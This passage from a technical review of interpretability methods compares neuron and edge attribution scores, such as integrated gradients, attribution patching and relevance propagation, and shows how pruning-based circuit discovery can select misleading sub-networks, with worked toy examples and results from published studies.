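Here a is the list of all activations in the layer, and α scales them together from 0 to 1. In the example, the sum h₁ + h₂ rises from 0 to 2. The gradient of y is 1 over the first half of this range and 0 over the second half, so each neuron scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The activations must be scaled together, because if h₁ alone rose from 0 while h₂ stayed at 1, y would remain at 1 throughout and h₁ would score 0 as before.

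Khakzar and colleagues approximated the integral with 50 steps. They point out that integrated gradients with a baseline of zero are the continuous counterpart of the Shapley value. The two do not always agree exactly, but integrated gradients keep the property of completeness, meaning that a layer's scores add up to the output minus the output with the whole layer set to zero. In the example, z₁ scores 2 and z₂ scores −1, which add up to 1, as do the scores of h₁ and h₂.

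Because every layer's scores are amounts of the same output, Khakzar and colleagues rank all neurons in the network on one list. This somewhat favours neurons in narrow layers, where the total is divided among fewer neurons. A dead neuron, whose activation is 0 on the given input, scores exactly 0 under the Taylor score, integrated gradients and the Shapley value. A learned mask may give such a neuron a nonzero score, as Khakzar and colleagues found when they compared both approaches on the image classifier VGG-16.

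### Comparing two inputs

The scores above measure contributions against zero. Most research on language models uses a second input as the reference instead. Attribution patching estimates what would happen if a neuron took the activation it has on that input:

cⱼ = (aⱼ − aⱼ′) × ∂M/∂aⱼ

where aⱼ′ is the activation on the second input and M is the measure of success, such as the logit difference between two answers. The score of an edge from component u to component v follows the same pattern. It multiplies the change in u's output between the two inputs by the gradient of M with respect to v's input. Both are lists of numbers, so the score is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

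Scoring all the edges this way takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes, whereas patching the edges one at a time takes a forward pass for each edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) built circuits by keeping the highest-scoring edges.

Attribution patching is a variant of the Taylor score and has the same weakness. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that it underestimates even causally important edges when the measure M is locally flat around the original input. If M is the KL divergence from the whole model's output, every edge scores 0, because the divergence is at its minimum on the original input and its gradient there is zero.

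The usual remedy is EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) writes its score for an edge as

c = |(e′ − e) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(eₖ)|

where e and e′ are the edge's signals on the original and the second input, L is the loss, and the gradients come from m points between the two inputs. That study used m = 5. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that the resulting circuits are more faithful than those from plain attribution patching.

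Five points give only a coarse approximation. If the second input in the example makes h₁ and h₂ zero, and the five points lie at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way to the original, the gradients of y are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each neuron then scores 0.4 instead of 0.5. A score of 0.4 is still far better than 0, because ranking requires only approximate scores.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with a score for the output and passes it back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it supplied. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, state the rule as

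Rᵢ←ⱼ = (sᵢⱼ / sⱼ) × Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the score of neuron j, sᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times its weight on the connection to j, and sⱼ is the total that j receives. A neuron's own score is the sum of the shares that come back to it. One forward and one backward pass are enough, and the method can score single weights as well as neurons. Each layer's scores add up to the same total, as with integrated gradients.

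The result depends on whether the bias receives a share of the score. In the example, z₁ contributes 2 and z₂ contributes −1 to y = 1, and these are their scores. If the bias receives no share, h₁ and h₂ each get half of both scores, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the bias of −1 in z₂ counts as an input to z₂, it receives a score of 1, and h₁ and h₂ each score 0, as under the Taylor score. *RelP* (2025) combines relevance propagation with attribution patching by replacing the gradient with the coefficients of this backward pass.

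The table gives the score of h₁ in the example. h₂ always has the same score as h₁, so a method that divided all of y or z₂ between them would give each 0.5. For the two patching methods, the second input has h₁ = h₂ = 0.

| Score | Approximate cost for one input | h₁ for y ("or") | h₁ for z₂ ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | One forward pass per neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Taylor | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 1 |
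| Shapley value | 2ⁿ forward passes for a layer of n neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 50 forward, 50 backward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with 5 steps | 5 forward, 5 backward | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Relevance propagation without biases | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues argue that gradients in deep networks are noisy, and that integrated gradients, which averages them, inherits the noise when it scores hidden parts of a network. A four-neuron example cannot show this problem, so the choice between methods also depends on tests in real networks.

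### Activity without contribution

A simpler way to look for task-specific neurons is to record which ones respond more strongly to one kind of input than to another, much as neuroscientists look for specialised brain regions. This stronger response, called selectivity, is a correlation between input and activation. It does not show whether the rest of the network uses the activation.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrases "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which require "are" and "is", to illustrate the difference between a neuron's response to an input and its effect on the output. Many neurons may distinguish "keys" from "key" without affecting the verb. Attribution patching multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two phrases, which measures its response, by the gradient,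 which measures how much the choice of verb depends on that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the change and affects the verb.

A test of selectivity can also miss important neurons. It would miss the 12 that Yavuz zeroed because their activations were almost constant, although the model relied on their steady output. Attribution patching between two questions about capitals would also give these neurons low scores, because their activations hardly differ between the questions. A score measured against zero would detect them.

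### From a ranking to a sub-network

To get a sub-network, researchers rank neurons or connections by score and keep those at or above a cutoff. For a density of 10%, the mask is 1 for the top-scoring 10% of neurons and 0 for the rest. Han and colleagues used a density of 0.1% on six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they summed each neuron's scores over all examples, dropped the neurons with negative totals and kept the top 0.1% of the rest, which left 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per model. Because the scores are approximations, they then ablated the selected neurons to test their effect.

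A rule that keeps only positive scores can change the network's output. In the four-neuron example, it removes z₂, which scores −1, and so raises y from 1 to 2. Researchers who want to reproduce the output therefore often rank by absolute value. A positive-only rule suits those looking for the parts that support the right answer.

A cutoff also cannot separate h₁ from h₂, because they always have the same score. It keeps both or drops both, while the smallest sufficient set contains only one of them. Dropping both is the more serious error, and the Taylor score can lead to this because it is 0 for each. Recalculating the scores after every removal avoids the error. Once h₁ is removed, ablating h₂ changes y from 1 to 0, so the ablation score of h₂ rises from 0 to 1. But repeated scoring loses much of the speed advantage.

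In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that attribution patching at low densities dropped the S-inhibition heads from the circuit for indirect object identification. These heads work together with other heads to steer the model away from the repeated name. The researchers used the attribution scores only for a rough first selection, then used Edge Pruning to learn a mask within it. The combination kept the S-inhibition heads and ran 46% faster than the baseline algorithms, with no loss of faithfulness.

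### Pruning language models with scores

If scores identify the parts that matter for a task, removing low-scoring parts should do less harm than removing parts by some cruder rule. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with single ablation of attention heads as the score:

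1. Collect 128 or 256 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).
2. Zero the output of one head at a time and measure how much the model's loss increases. Repeat this on three or five subsets of the problems and take the median.
3. Rescale the results so that the least important head has a factor of 1 and the most important a factor of 10.
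4. Multiply the size of each weight by the factor of its head. For weights in an MLP block, use the average factor of the heads in the same layer.
5. Set the weights with the lowest products to zero, choosing the cutoff to reach the intended density.

The comparison method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of the activations that reach it. It does not test how those activations affect the output. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

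| Density | Method | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: StrategyQA | Llama: ARC | Mistral: GSM8K | Mistral: StrategyQA | Mistral: ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Unpruned | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 55.2 |
| 90% | Wanda | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 46.4 | 65.1 | 34.0 |
| 90% | Head scores | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 45.7 | 65.3 | 34.2 |
| 80% | Wanda | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 34.9 |
| 80% | Head scores | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 | 44.4 | 64.8 | 33.4 |
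| 50% | Wanda | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 49.5 | 44.7 |
| 50% | Head scores | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 27.3 | 53.0 | 52.6 |

Head scores did better in most comparisons at densities of 80% and 90%, and by a wide margin for Llama on ARC-Challenge at 80%. On Mistral, the differences at those densities were at most 1.5 points. Sheth and colleagues suggest that they were small because importance is spread more evenly across Mistral's heads. In Llama, importance was concentrated in a few heads, mainly in layers 11 to 14 and near the two ends of the network.

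Lost reasoning ability doesn't easily explain some of the figures. Llama scored 6.9% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%, and Mistral did better on ARC-Challenge at 50% density than at 90%. The evaluation scored only the last line of each response and required a fixed format, so a pruned model could reason well and still get no credit if it formatted its answer badly. But Llama's collapse at 50% density was more general. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6 to 428, compared with 56 when it was pruned with Wanda. Sheth and colleagues blame the MLP weights, which were given borrowed scores because nobody had ablated those blocks.

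Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues used relevance propagation for more purposes. The results here are from their June 2025 paper, revised in May 2026 as *Attribution-Guided Pruning for Insight and Control*. For general compression, their scores had no clear advantage over Wanda. At 50% density, Llama-3-8B averaged 55.2% on standard tasks with relevance scores and 57.1% with Wanda, compared with 63.9% for the unpruned model. Keeping the largest weights gave only 38.8%, since a large weight on an inactive neuron contributes nothing.

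The scores were more useful for a single task. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues looked for circuits for indirect object identification in OPT-125M, a small language model, using sets of 128 sentences. They removed the lowest-scoring parts first and tracked accuracy. Relevance scores and Wanda both gave much sparser circuits of weights than plain gradients or activations did, and relevance scores gave the sparsest circuits when each method used its best settings. Wanda worked better when it ranked the weights within each row of a weight matrix, while relevance propagation worked better when it ranked all the weights together.

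They also removed unwanted behaviour from the same model. They scored every part twice, once on ordinary text and once on 93 prompts that had led to highly toxic responses, and subtracted the second score from the first. The parts with the lowest results matter for the toxic responses but little for anything else. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the first layers of the MLP blocks, clearly lowered the average toxicity without worsening perplexity. Removing about 7,000 weights (0.03%) made another set of responses less repetitive. The results for individual prompts come from prompts that were also used to select the neurons, so they do not show how well the change carries over to new ones.

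### Scores for step-by-step reasoning

A contribution score measures a component's effect on some output. For a model that reasons in text before it answers, it is not obvious which output to use. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) tested several choices on four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Two had been trained to reason using outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and two were ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The task was GSM8K, and an attention head's score was the increase in loss when its output was replaced with its average activation.

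The loss on the final answer does little to distinguish most heads, because by then the model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning and only needs to copy it. In all four models the average loss on the answer was at most 0.0036, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.6% for each correct token, and ablating most heads hardly changed this loss. In the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a single head accounted for at least 97% of the total score, so the ranking of the hundreds of other heads was nearly arbitrary.

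Mishra then removed the lowest-scoring heads, 40 of 336 in one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models and 44 of 336 in the other. Accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower when the scores came from the answer than when they came from the reasoning text. The results for the 7-billion-parameter models were inconclusive, with differences of −1.1 and 20.5 points and wide margins of error. Perplexity was a poor measure of the damage, and in the larger models it sometimes gave the opposite result from accuracy.

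Saturation may not be the whole explanation. In a control, Mishra avoided saturation by removing the reasoning text before scoring the heads on the final answer, which made the answer hard to predict. Pruning by those scores was just as harmful and lowered performance by 27.6 and 35.9 points compared with pruning by scores from the reasoning text. A head can be essential for writing out the steps but contribute little to an answer given without them. The finding also does not apply directly to Sheth and colleagues' work because, as Mishra notes, they did not score an answer that followed the model's own reasoning.

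One of the smaller models has about 250,000 MLP neurons, and ablating a single neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that the set-up could reliably detect. Mishra ranked neurons, singly and in groups, on each half of the data and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

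The effects of single neurons were also not additive. For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the effect of ablating the whole group with the sum of the effects of ablating each neuron separately. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which would mean that removing the neurons helps, but ablating the whole group did harm in 45 cases. Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons. Rounding error may have contributed, since each separate effect was too small to measure, although random errors would be very unlikely to give the same sign 50 times.

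Neuron-level sub-networks may still exist. Han and colleagues selected sets of more than a thousand neurons each, so the neurons in a set can have a measurable combined effect even if it is doubtful whether any one of them belongs there. Other researchers have found that a few neurons sometimes have large effects in tasks with short, fixed answers.

Finally, Mishra tried to separate reasoning from general ability by subtracting each head's and neuron's score on comparable text without reasoning from its score on reasoning text. For heads, the adjusted ranking differed from the ordinary one no more than adjusted rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other. For neurons, ablating the top 1% by adjusted score raised the loss on reasoning text by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by ordinary score and less than 0.1 for random groups.

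Mishra concludes that the parts important for reasoning are largely those important in general. The result for heads supports this, at least within one family of models and one kind of mathematics problem. The neuron test is weaker evidence because it measured only the damage to reasoning, and ablating neurons needed for all text will also damage reasoning.

### Scoring whole paths

A neuron's score combines everything that the neuron does, so a score near zero can conceal large effects in opposite directions. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, avoid this by scoring each path from the input to the output separately. For a path through neurons 0, 1, …, L, the score is

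C = ∫₀¹ (∂a_L/∂a_{L−1}) × … × (∂a₁/∂a₀) × (∂a₀/∂α) dα

Each factor is the effect of one neuron on the next, and α moves the input from a baseline to its actual value, as in integrated gradients. In the four-neuron example, with h₁ and h₂ as the inputs, there are four paths:

| Path | Score |
|---|---|
| h₁ → z₁ → y | 1 |
| h₁ → z₂ → y | −0.5 |
| h₂ → z₁ → y | 1 |
| h₂ → z₂ → y | −0.5 |

The scores of the two paths through h₁ add up to its score of 0.5, those of the two through z₁ to 2, those of the two through z₂ to −1, and those of all four to y = 1. Liu and colleagues use the term hierarchical completeness to mean that the score of any neuron, edge or sub-network is the sum over the paths through it, so one can compare scores at different levels. Their path score is mathematically the same as one from 2020, but they added the hierarchy and a practical way to find the strongest paths.

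A network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons and 784 inputs has about 10²⁸ paths, too many to list. The search by Liu and colleagues builds paths one neuron at a time and calculates an upper limit on the score each unfinished path could reach when completed. It always extends the unfinished path with the highest limit. When a finished path scores higher than every remaining limit, no undiscovered path can beat it. The search found the 100,000 strongest paths in this network in 11 minutes on a laptop.

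Liu and colleagues' main example is a neuron in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The neuron was active on images of a 3 but added almost nothing to the network's score for "3". This could mean that the later layers ignore the neuron or that its effects cancel out, and neuron scores cannot distinguish the two. The 16,384 paths from the neuron to the output had strong positive and negative contributions of similar total size, which showed that its effects cancelled out. Liu and colleagues also ablated the 100 strongest of these paths under many conditions, and the effects closely matched the path scores.

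They report that less than 0.1% of the paths in such a network account for half of the output, compared with about 1% of the edges or nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. They describe the computation as sparser at the level of paths, which is true in percentage terms. But the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% of them is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is 13 neurons. Describing the computation by paths therefore gives more detail but does not necessarily make the description shorter.

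The method does not yet extend to single neurons in language models. For GPT-2 small, the table of effects between just two layers would take up 2.5 terabytes. Liu and colleagues applied it to pairs of attention heads in an image-recognition transformer and again found positive and negative contributions that largely cancelled out.

A path score measures a path's contribution within the whole network, which is different from what a sub-network does alone. In the example, the paths through h₁ have a total score of 0.5, but h₁ alone produces the full output of 1 when h₂ is set to zero.

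## Why preserving the output can select the wrong neurons

A mask that preserves a network's output can keep neurons that played no part in producing it. Consider a network in which two neurons with activations a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2 feed two further neurons, d and e, which determine the output y:

d = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)

e = ReLU(a₂)

y = d + e/2

On this input, d = ReLU(−1) = 0 and e = 2, so y = 1. This output comes entirely through a₂ and e. If we keep only a₁ and d and set a₂ and e to zero, d becomes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, and y is still 1.

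Keeping only a₂ and e also gives y = 1. Both pairs contain half of the neurons and reproduce the output exactly, so they score equally on the pruning objective.

Some common checks also fail to distinguish a₁ and d from a₂ and e. *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to search for circuits, warns that a highly faithful circuit can be an artefact of the reward. One of its checks compares the circuit with a random one of the same size. The pair a₁ and d passes because the four pairs other than these two all give y = 0. Another check is the removal test. Removing a₁ and d leaves y at 1, which correctly counts against them, but removing a₂ and e also leaves y at 1, because d then switches on, so the test counts against both pairs.

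Contribution scores do better here, although not all of them agree:

| Neuron | Activation | Taylor score | Effect of ablating it alone | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Taylor score picks out a₂ and e, but ablating a₂ alone doesn't change the output, because d compensates. The Taylor score doesn't capture this compensation because it uses the slope of the output at the original activations, where d is off. That makes it a poor estimate of the effect of ablation, but a better guide to which neurons carried the signal. The exact Shapley value gives a₁ half the credit, since a₁ could have produced the output without a₂.

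### How pruning activates dead neurons

Khakzar and colleagues identified this problem in image classifiers. In their view, a ReLU network encodes an image in its active neurons. An activation above zero means a feature is present, and zero means it is absent, so they argue that a dead neuron contributes nothing to the output.

Their lemma states that a dead neuron has a Shapley value of zero when the baseline is zero. A dead neuron outputs zero, so whatever its weights, it contributes zero to the sum that each neuron in the next layer receives. Adding it to any set of neurons from its own layer therefore changes nothing, and its Shapley value, which is the average of these effects, is zero.

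The lemma assumes that the dead neuron's activation stays at zero. But pruning also removes neurons from earlier layers, which can make the dead neuron active, as happened to neuron d. Khakzar and colleagues call a sub-network containing such reactivated neurons an artificial construct, because it does not reflect how the original network encoded the input.

The lemma also depends on using zero as the baseline. Suppose a second input gives a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 2, so that d = 1 and y = 2. Attribution patching between the two inputs gives d a score of (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, which equals the change in y from the second input to the original. A neuron that is dead on one input can therefore account for the difference between the two outputs.

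To show how badly the pruning objective can go wrong, Khakzar and colleagues built a greedy algorithm that looks for irrelevant neurons on purpose:

1. Calculate the Taylor score of every neuron, ignoring its sign.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring neurons, but skip any neuron whose score is exactly zero.
3. Recalculate the scores in the pruned network and repeat until the target density is reached.

Ordinary greedy pruning would remove dead neurons first. This version keeps them, and as it removes active neurons, some of the dead ones become active and help produce the output.

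In a test on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, pruning to preserve the output removed 90% of the neurons, and about 69% of those it kept were originally dead. The comparison method, Distillation Guided Routing, learns a gate for each part of the network and has no rule that favours dead neurons. When all its gates started at 1, about 8% of the neurons in its top 10% were originally dead. Selecting neurons by Taylor scores or integrated gradients avoids dead neurons by construction, as long as the cutoff is above zero.

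The 69% comes from an algorithm designed to fail, so it shows what the objective allows, not how often the problem occurs. The 8% is more relevant to practice and is fairly small. It also fits the earlier finding that switching off the most critical channels in VGG-16 sharply lowered accuracy. Khakzar and colleagues found originally dead neurons in the selections of every pruning method they tested, at densities of 1%, 10% and 20%.

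### The effect of the starting gates

Distillation Guided Routing did worse when its gates started at random values between 0 and 1, and the neurons it selected overlapped much less with those selected by integrated gradients. Wang, Su and colleagues had started all gates at 1 without discussing the choice. Khakzar and colleagues think this choice explains why the method found meaningful sub-networks in that earlier work.

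The four-neuron example suggests a reason. Put gates g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄ on a₁, a₂, d and e. The output becomes

y = g₃ × ReLU(g₁ − 2g₂) + g₄ × g₂

If every gate starts at 1, then g₁ − 2g₂ = −1 and d is off. Small changes to g₁ and g₃ do not affect y, so only the penalty acts on these gates, and it closes them. The neurons left after training are a₂ and e.

Suppose g₁ starts at 0.9, g₂ at 0.2 and the other two at 0.5. Then g₁ − 2g₂ = 0.5, so d is on at the start, and y is only 0.35. Opening g₂ further would reduce the signal through d by more than it adds through e. Training therefore closes g₂ and opens g₁ and g₃, moving towards a₁ and d. If g₁ and g₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, d is on at the start in a quarter of cases.

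### Images reconstructed from a sub-network

A count of dead neurons does not show whether a sub-network encodes the important parts of an image. To examine this, Khakzar and colleagues froze the weights, restricted the network to one sub-network, and adjusted an image by gradient descent to maximize the response.

With the full network and a photograph of figs, this produced generic features of the "fig" category. With all neurons active on the photograph, it produced something close to the photograph. When only 2% of the neurons were kept, sub-networks chosen by contribution scores still produced figs, as did Distillation Guided Routing with gates that started at 1, while the other pruning methods produced images that resembled noise.

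They also took each method's top-ranked neuron in the last convolutional layer for a photograph of a bird and generated an image that strongly activated it. The top neuron under both contribution scores responded to features of the bird's eye. With gates that started at 1, the top neuron responded to feathers. The top neurons from the remaining methods had no visible connection to the bird.

These pictures support the count of dead neurons, including the finding that starting at 1 largely avoids the problem. But they are a few examples judged by eye, and Khakzar and colleagues note that visual evaluation can be unreliable.

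### Local linearity and the pathway gradient

Khakzar and colleagues also used the selected neurons to determine which pixels mattered. The usual method is to calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. But in a deep network, a tiny change to the image can switch neurons on or off, which can change this gradient abruptly.

They therefore built an approximate network for each image that keeps the selected neurons and replaces every other neuron with a constant equal to its original activation. They proved that this network is exactly linear within some distance of the image, so its gradient is constant there. The proof requires ReLU neurons and a positive activation in every selected neuron. Selecting neurons by Taylor scores or integrated gradients ensures positive activations if the cutoff is above zero.

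The distance to the nearest switch is

ε = min |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖

where zⱼ is the sum that neuron j receives before the ReLU, and ∇zⱼ is the gradient of that sum with respect to the input. The minimum runs over the neurons that can still change. A neuron switches where its sum crosses zero, so if no sum is exactly zero, there is some room before the first switch.

A dead neuron with a sum of −1 also stays off under small enough changes to its inputs, so dead neurons do not usually prevent local linearity. The result is therefore weak evidence that contribution scores select the right neurons. Freezing the unselected neurons can still enlarge the linear region. In the example, with a₁ and a₂ as the inputs, d switches on at a distance of 1/√2 (about 0.71). If d is frozen at zero, the output is a₂/2 up to a distance of 2, where a₂ reaches zero. The proof does not guarantee a region of any useful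 size in a real network.

The approximate network also differs from an isolated sub-network because its frozen neurons supply their original activations. On the original image, its output therefore equals the full network's output whichever neurons one selects, so we cannot use its accuracy on that image to judge the selection.

The "pathway gradient" is the gradient of this approximate network with respect to the pixels. As a first check, Khakzar and colleagues replaced the weights of ResNet-50 with random ones, layer by layer, and found that the resulting maps changed, which does not happen with every method for explaining images.

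Two further tests removed pixels. One removed pixels starting with the least important and measured how much the output changed. The other removed the most important pixels, retrained the network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Retraining guards against output changes that occur merely because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. The table shows the area under the curve for each test, and lower is better for both.

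| Method | Removal, CIFAR-10 | Removal, Birdsnap | Removal, ImageNet | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway gradient, neurons chosen by integrated gradients | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Pathway gradient, neurons chosen by Taylor scores | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
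| Plain gradient | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |

The pathway gradient clearly beat methods that score pixels directly. Khakzar and colleagues suggest this is because neighbouring pixels belong to the same object, so removing one has little effect, whereas a neuron responds to a whole group of related pixels.

Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the results confirm their choice of neurons, but the tests support this only indirectly. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer and selects no sub-network, did about as well. The comparison also did not include maps from sub-networks found by pruning, which Khakzar and colleagues considered senseless to use for this purpose. The tests show that the pathway gradient finds important pixels, but not that learned masks would find less important ones.

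### The same problem without dead neurons

Pruning can change what a part of a network computes even if that part is not dead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context distortion" for the general case, in which replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit can then score well because it suits the replacement signals.

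They tested whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They used four search methods to produce many circuits of equal size for four tasks in pretrained language models. For each pair of circuits from the same method, they compared two measures on separate sets of prompts. The first was faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. The second, for most tasks, was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model.

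When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the more faithful circuit gave the worse answers in 13.2% of pairs from a method that learns masks over edges, and in 24.4% of pairs from EAP-IG, which ranks edges by contribution scores. When the replacement was zero, this happened in 37.6% to 44.1% of pairs across the four methods. In the pairs where it happened, the more faithful circuit was on average only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse with signals from other prompts. With zeros, the average difference for learned edge masks was 11.75 points.

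Geng and colleagues then took 100 pairs of circuits for which faithfulness still ranked the worse circuit higher on new prompts. They restored the full model's own signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, and in 96 cases the ranking reversed. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 random selections for each pair, so a typical restoration may not have worked, but each success also had to hold on a second set of prompts. This is good evidence that altered inputs contribute to the problem, but it doesn't show which circuit is closer to the model's normal computation, because the circuits' answers were also measured with replaced signals.

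A related problem arises when researchers learn which direction in a layer's activations to copy from one input to another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this copying can change the output by activating a "dormant parallel pathway", much as removing a₂ activates d. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that other researchers dispute this interpretation of one case and offers a more general explanation.

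One study compared copying learned directions with copying the whole state, which involves no learning. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction just before the output changed the model's preference between two answers three times as much as copying the whole state. This can happen because the rest of the state shifts the preference the other way. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole state, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess across the models tested, so the objective was largely responsible for it. Training a mask only to make the right answer more probable similarly favors leaving out parts that oppose that answer.

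### Adversarial ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that masks can also omit most of the parts a model uses. They studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and the parts were rank-one pieces of its weight matrices rather than neurons. Each piece reads the incoming activations along one direction and writes its result along another, and the pieces of a matrix add up to approximately the original. About 10,000 pieces were in use across the model's 24 decomposed matrices.

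For a given prompt, they learned an importance value g between 0 and 1 for each piece at each token position. Ordinary masking multiplies every piece by its g. In an adversarial test, the multiplier can instead take any value between g and 1:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r between 0 and 1

An optimiser searches for the values of r that damage the output most. A piece with g = 0 can be fully absent, fully present or anything in between, while a piece with g = 1 always stays. If the pieces outside the sub-network do not matter, no combination of them should change the output.

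This test distinguishes the two pairs in the four-neuron example. If we keep a₁ and d, the optimiser can restore a₂ without e, which switches d off and reduces y from 1 to 0. If we keep a₂ and e, restoring any amount of a₁ and d doesn't change y, because a₂ holds d at zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained masks of both kinds on several prompts. One was "< u , v", where the model has to use the earlier opening bracket to predict ">".

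| Prompt | Prediction | Probability in the full model | Pieces kept by ordinary masking | Pieces kept with adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "< u , v" | ">" | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |
| "The princess lost" | "her" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| "The prince lost" | "his" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |

The 14 pieces predicted the closing bracket under ordinary masking but failed completely under adversarial ablation. For "her", the six pieces raised the probability from 0.586 to 0.895, but adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser chooses r, reduced it to less than 0.0005. Random values of r raised the probability to 0.969, so testing only random values would have suggested that the six pieces fully accounted for the prediction.

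In an ablation inside the larger bracket sub-network, which has 158 pieces, ordinary masking made an essential part of the model's computation look unnecessary. In the full model, removing the output pieces of the second attention layer at the "v" position reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the sub-network reduced it to 0.021 under adversarial ablation but left it at about 1 under ordinary masking.

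The small sub-networks are partly right. The six pieces for "her" are nearly the same as the strongest contributors in the two main routes through the 150-piece sub-network, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". Bushnaq and colleagues explain that these pieces are enough to make "her" probable but do not suppress the computations that would predict other words. The small sub-networks leave out parts that the model uses, whereas Khakzar and colleagues found masks that included parts the model does not use.

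The difference in size is partly due to the settings. The penalty on the number of pieces was stronger in the ordinary search than in the adversarial one, by a factor of two for the bracket and 20 for "his". A weaker penalty in the ordinary search would probably have left more than 14 or six pieces, but the difference in penalties does not explain why the small sub-networks fail the adversarial test.

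### Costs and limits of the remedies

In Distillation Guided Routing, starting all gates at 1 takes no extra work and prevents most of the damage, but some originally dead neurons remain. This evidence comes from one method on one image classifier. It does not show whether starting at 1 also works for hard-concrete gates, which take new random values at every training step and so keep changing which parts are active.

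A researcher can exclude dead neurons by running the full network once and holding every neuron with zero activation at zero during the search. This rules out d in the example, but a neuron with a tiny activation can still become strongly active. The method also works poorly for a mask that covers a whole task, because a neuron that is dead on one input may be essential on another. Many language models, including the one that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, use the GELU function, a smooth relative of ReLU that seldom gives exactly zero, so they may have almost no dead neurons to exclude.

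Contribution scores take little compute, but a set of high-scoring neurons may fail when run alone, because removing the other neurons changes its inputs. A researcher could learn a mask over only the high-scoring parts, as Gu and colleagues did to save time. This would exclude dead neurons that score zero, but the mask could still include a misleading combination of active ones.

Of these remedies, adversarial ablation tests the dependence on missing parts most directly, but it also takes the most compute. Each training step includes a second search for the worst combination, which took four steps in the single-prompt searches. The resulting sub-networks are also much harder to understand, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 pieces behind "her".

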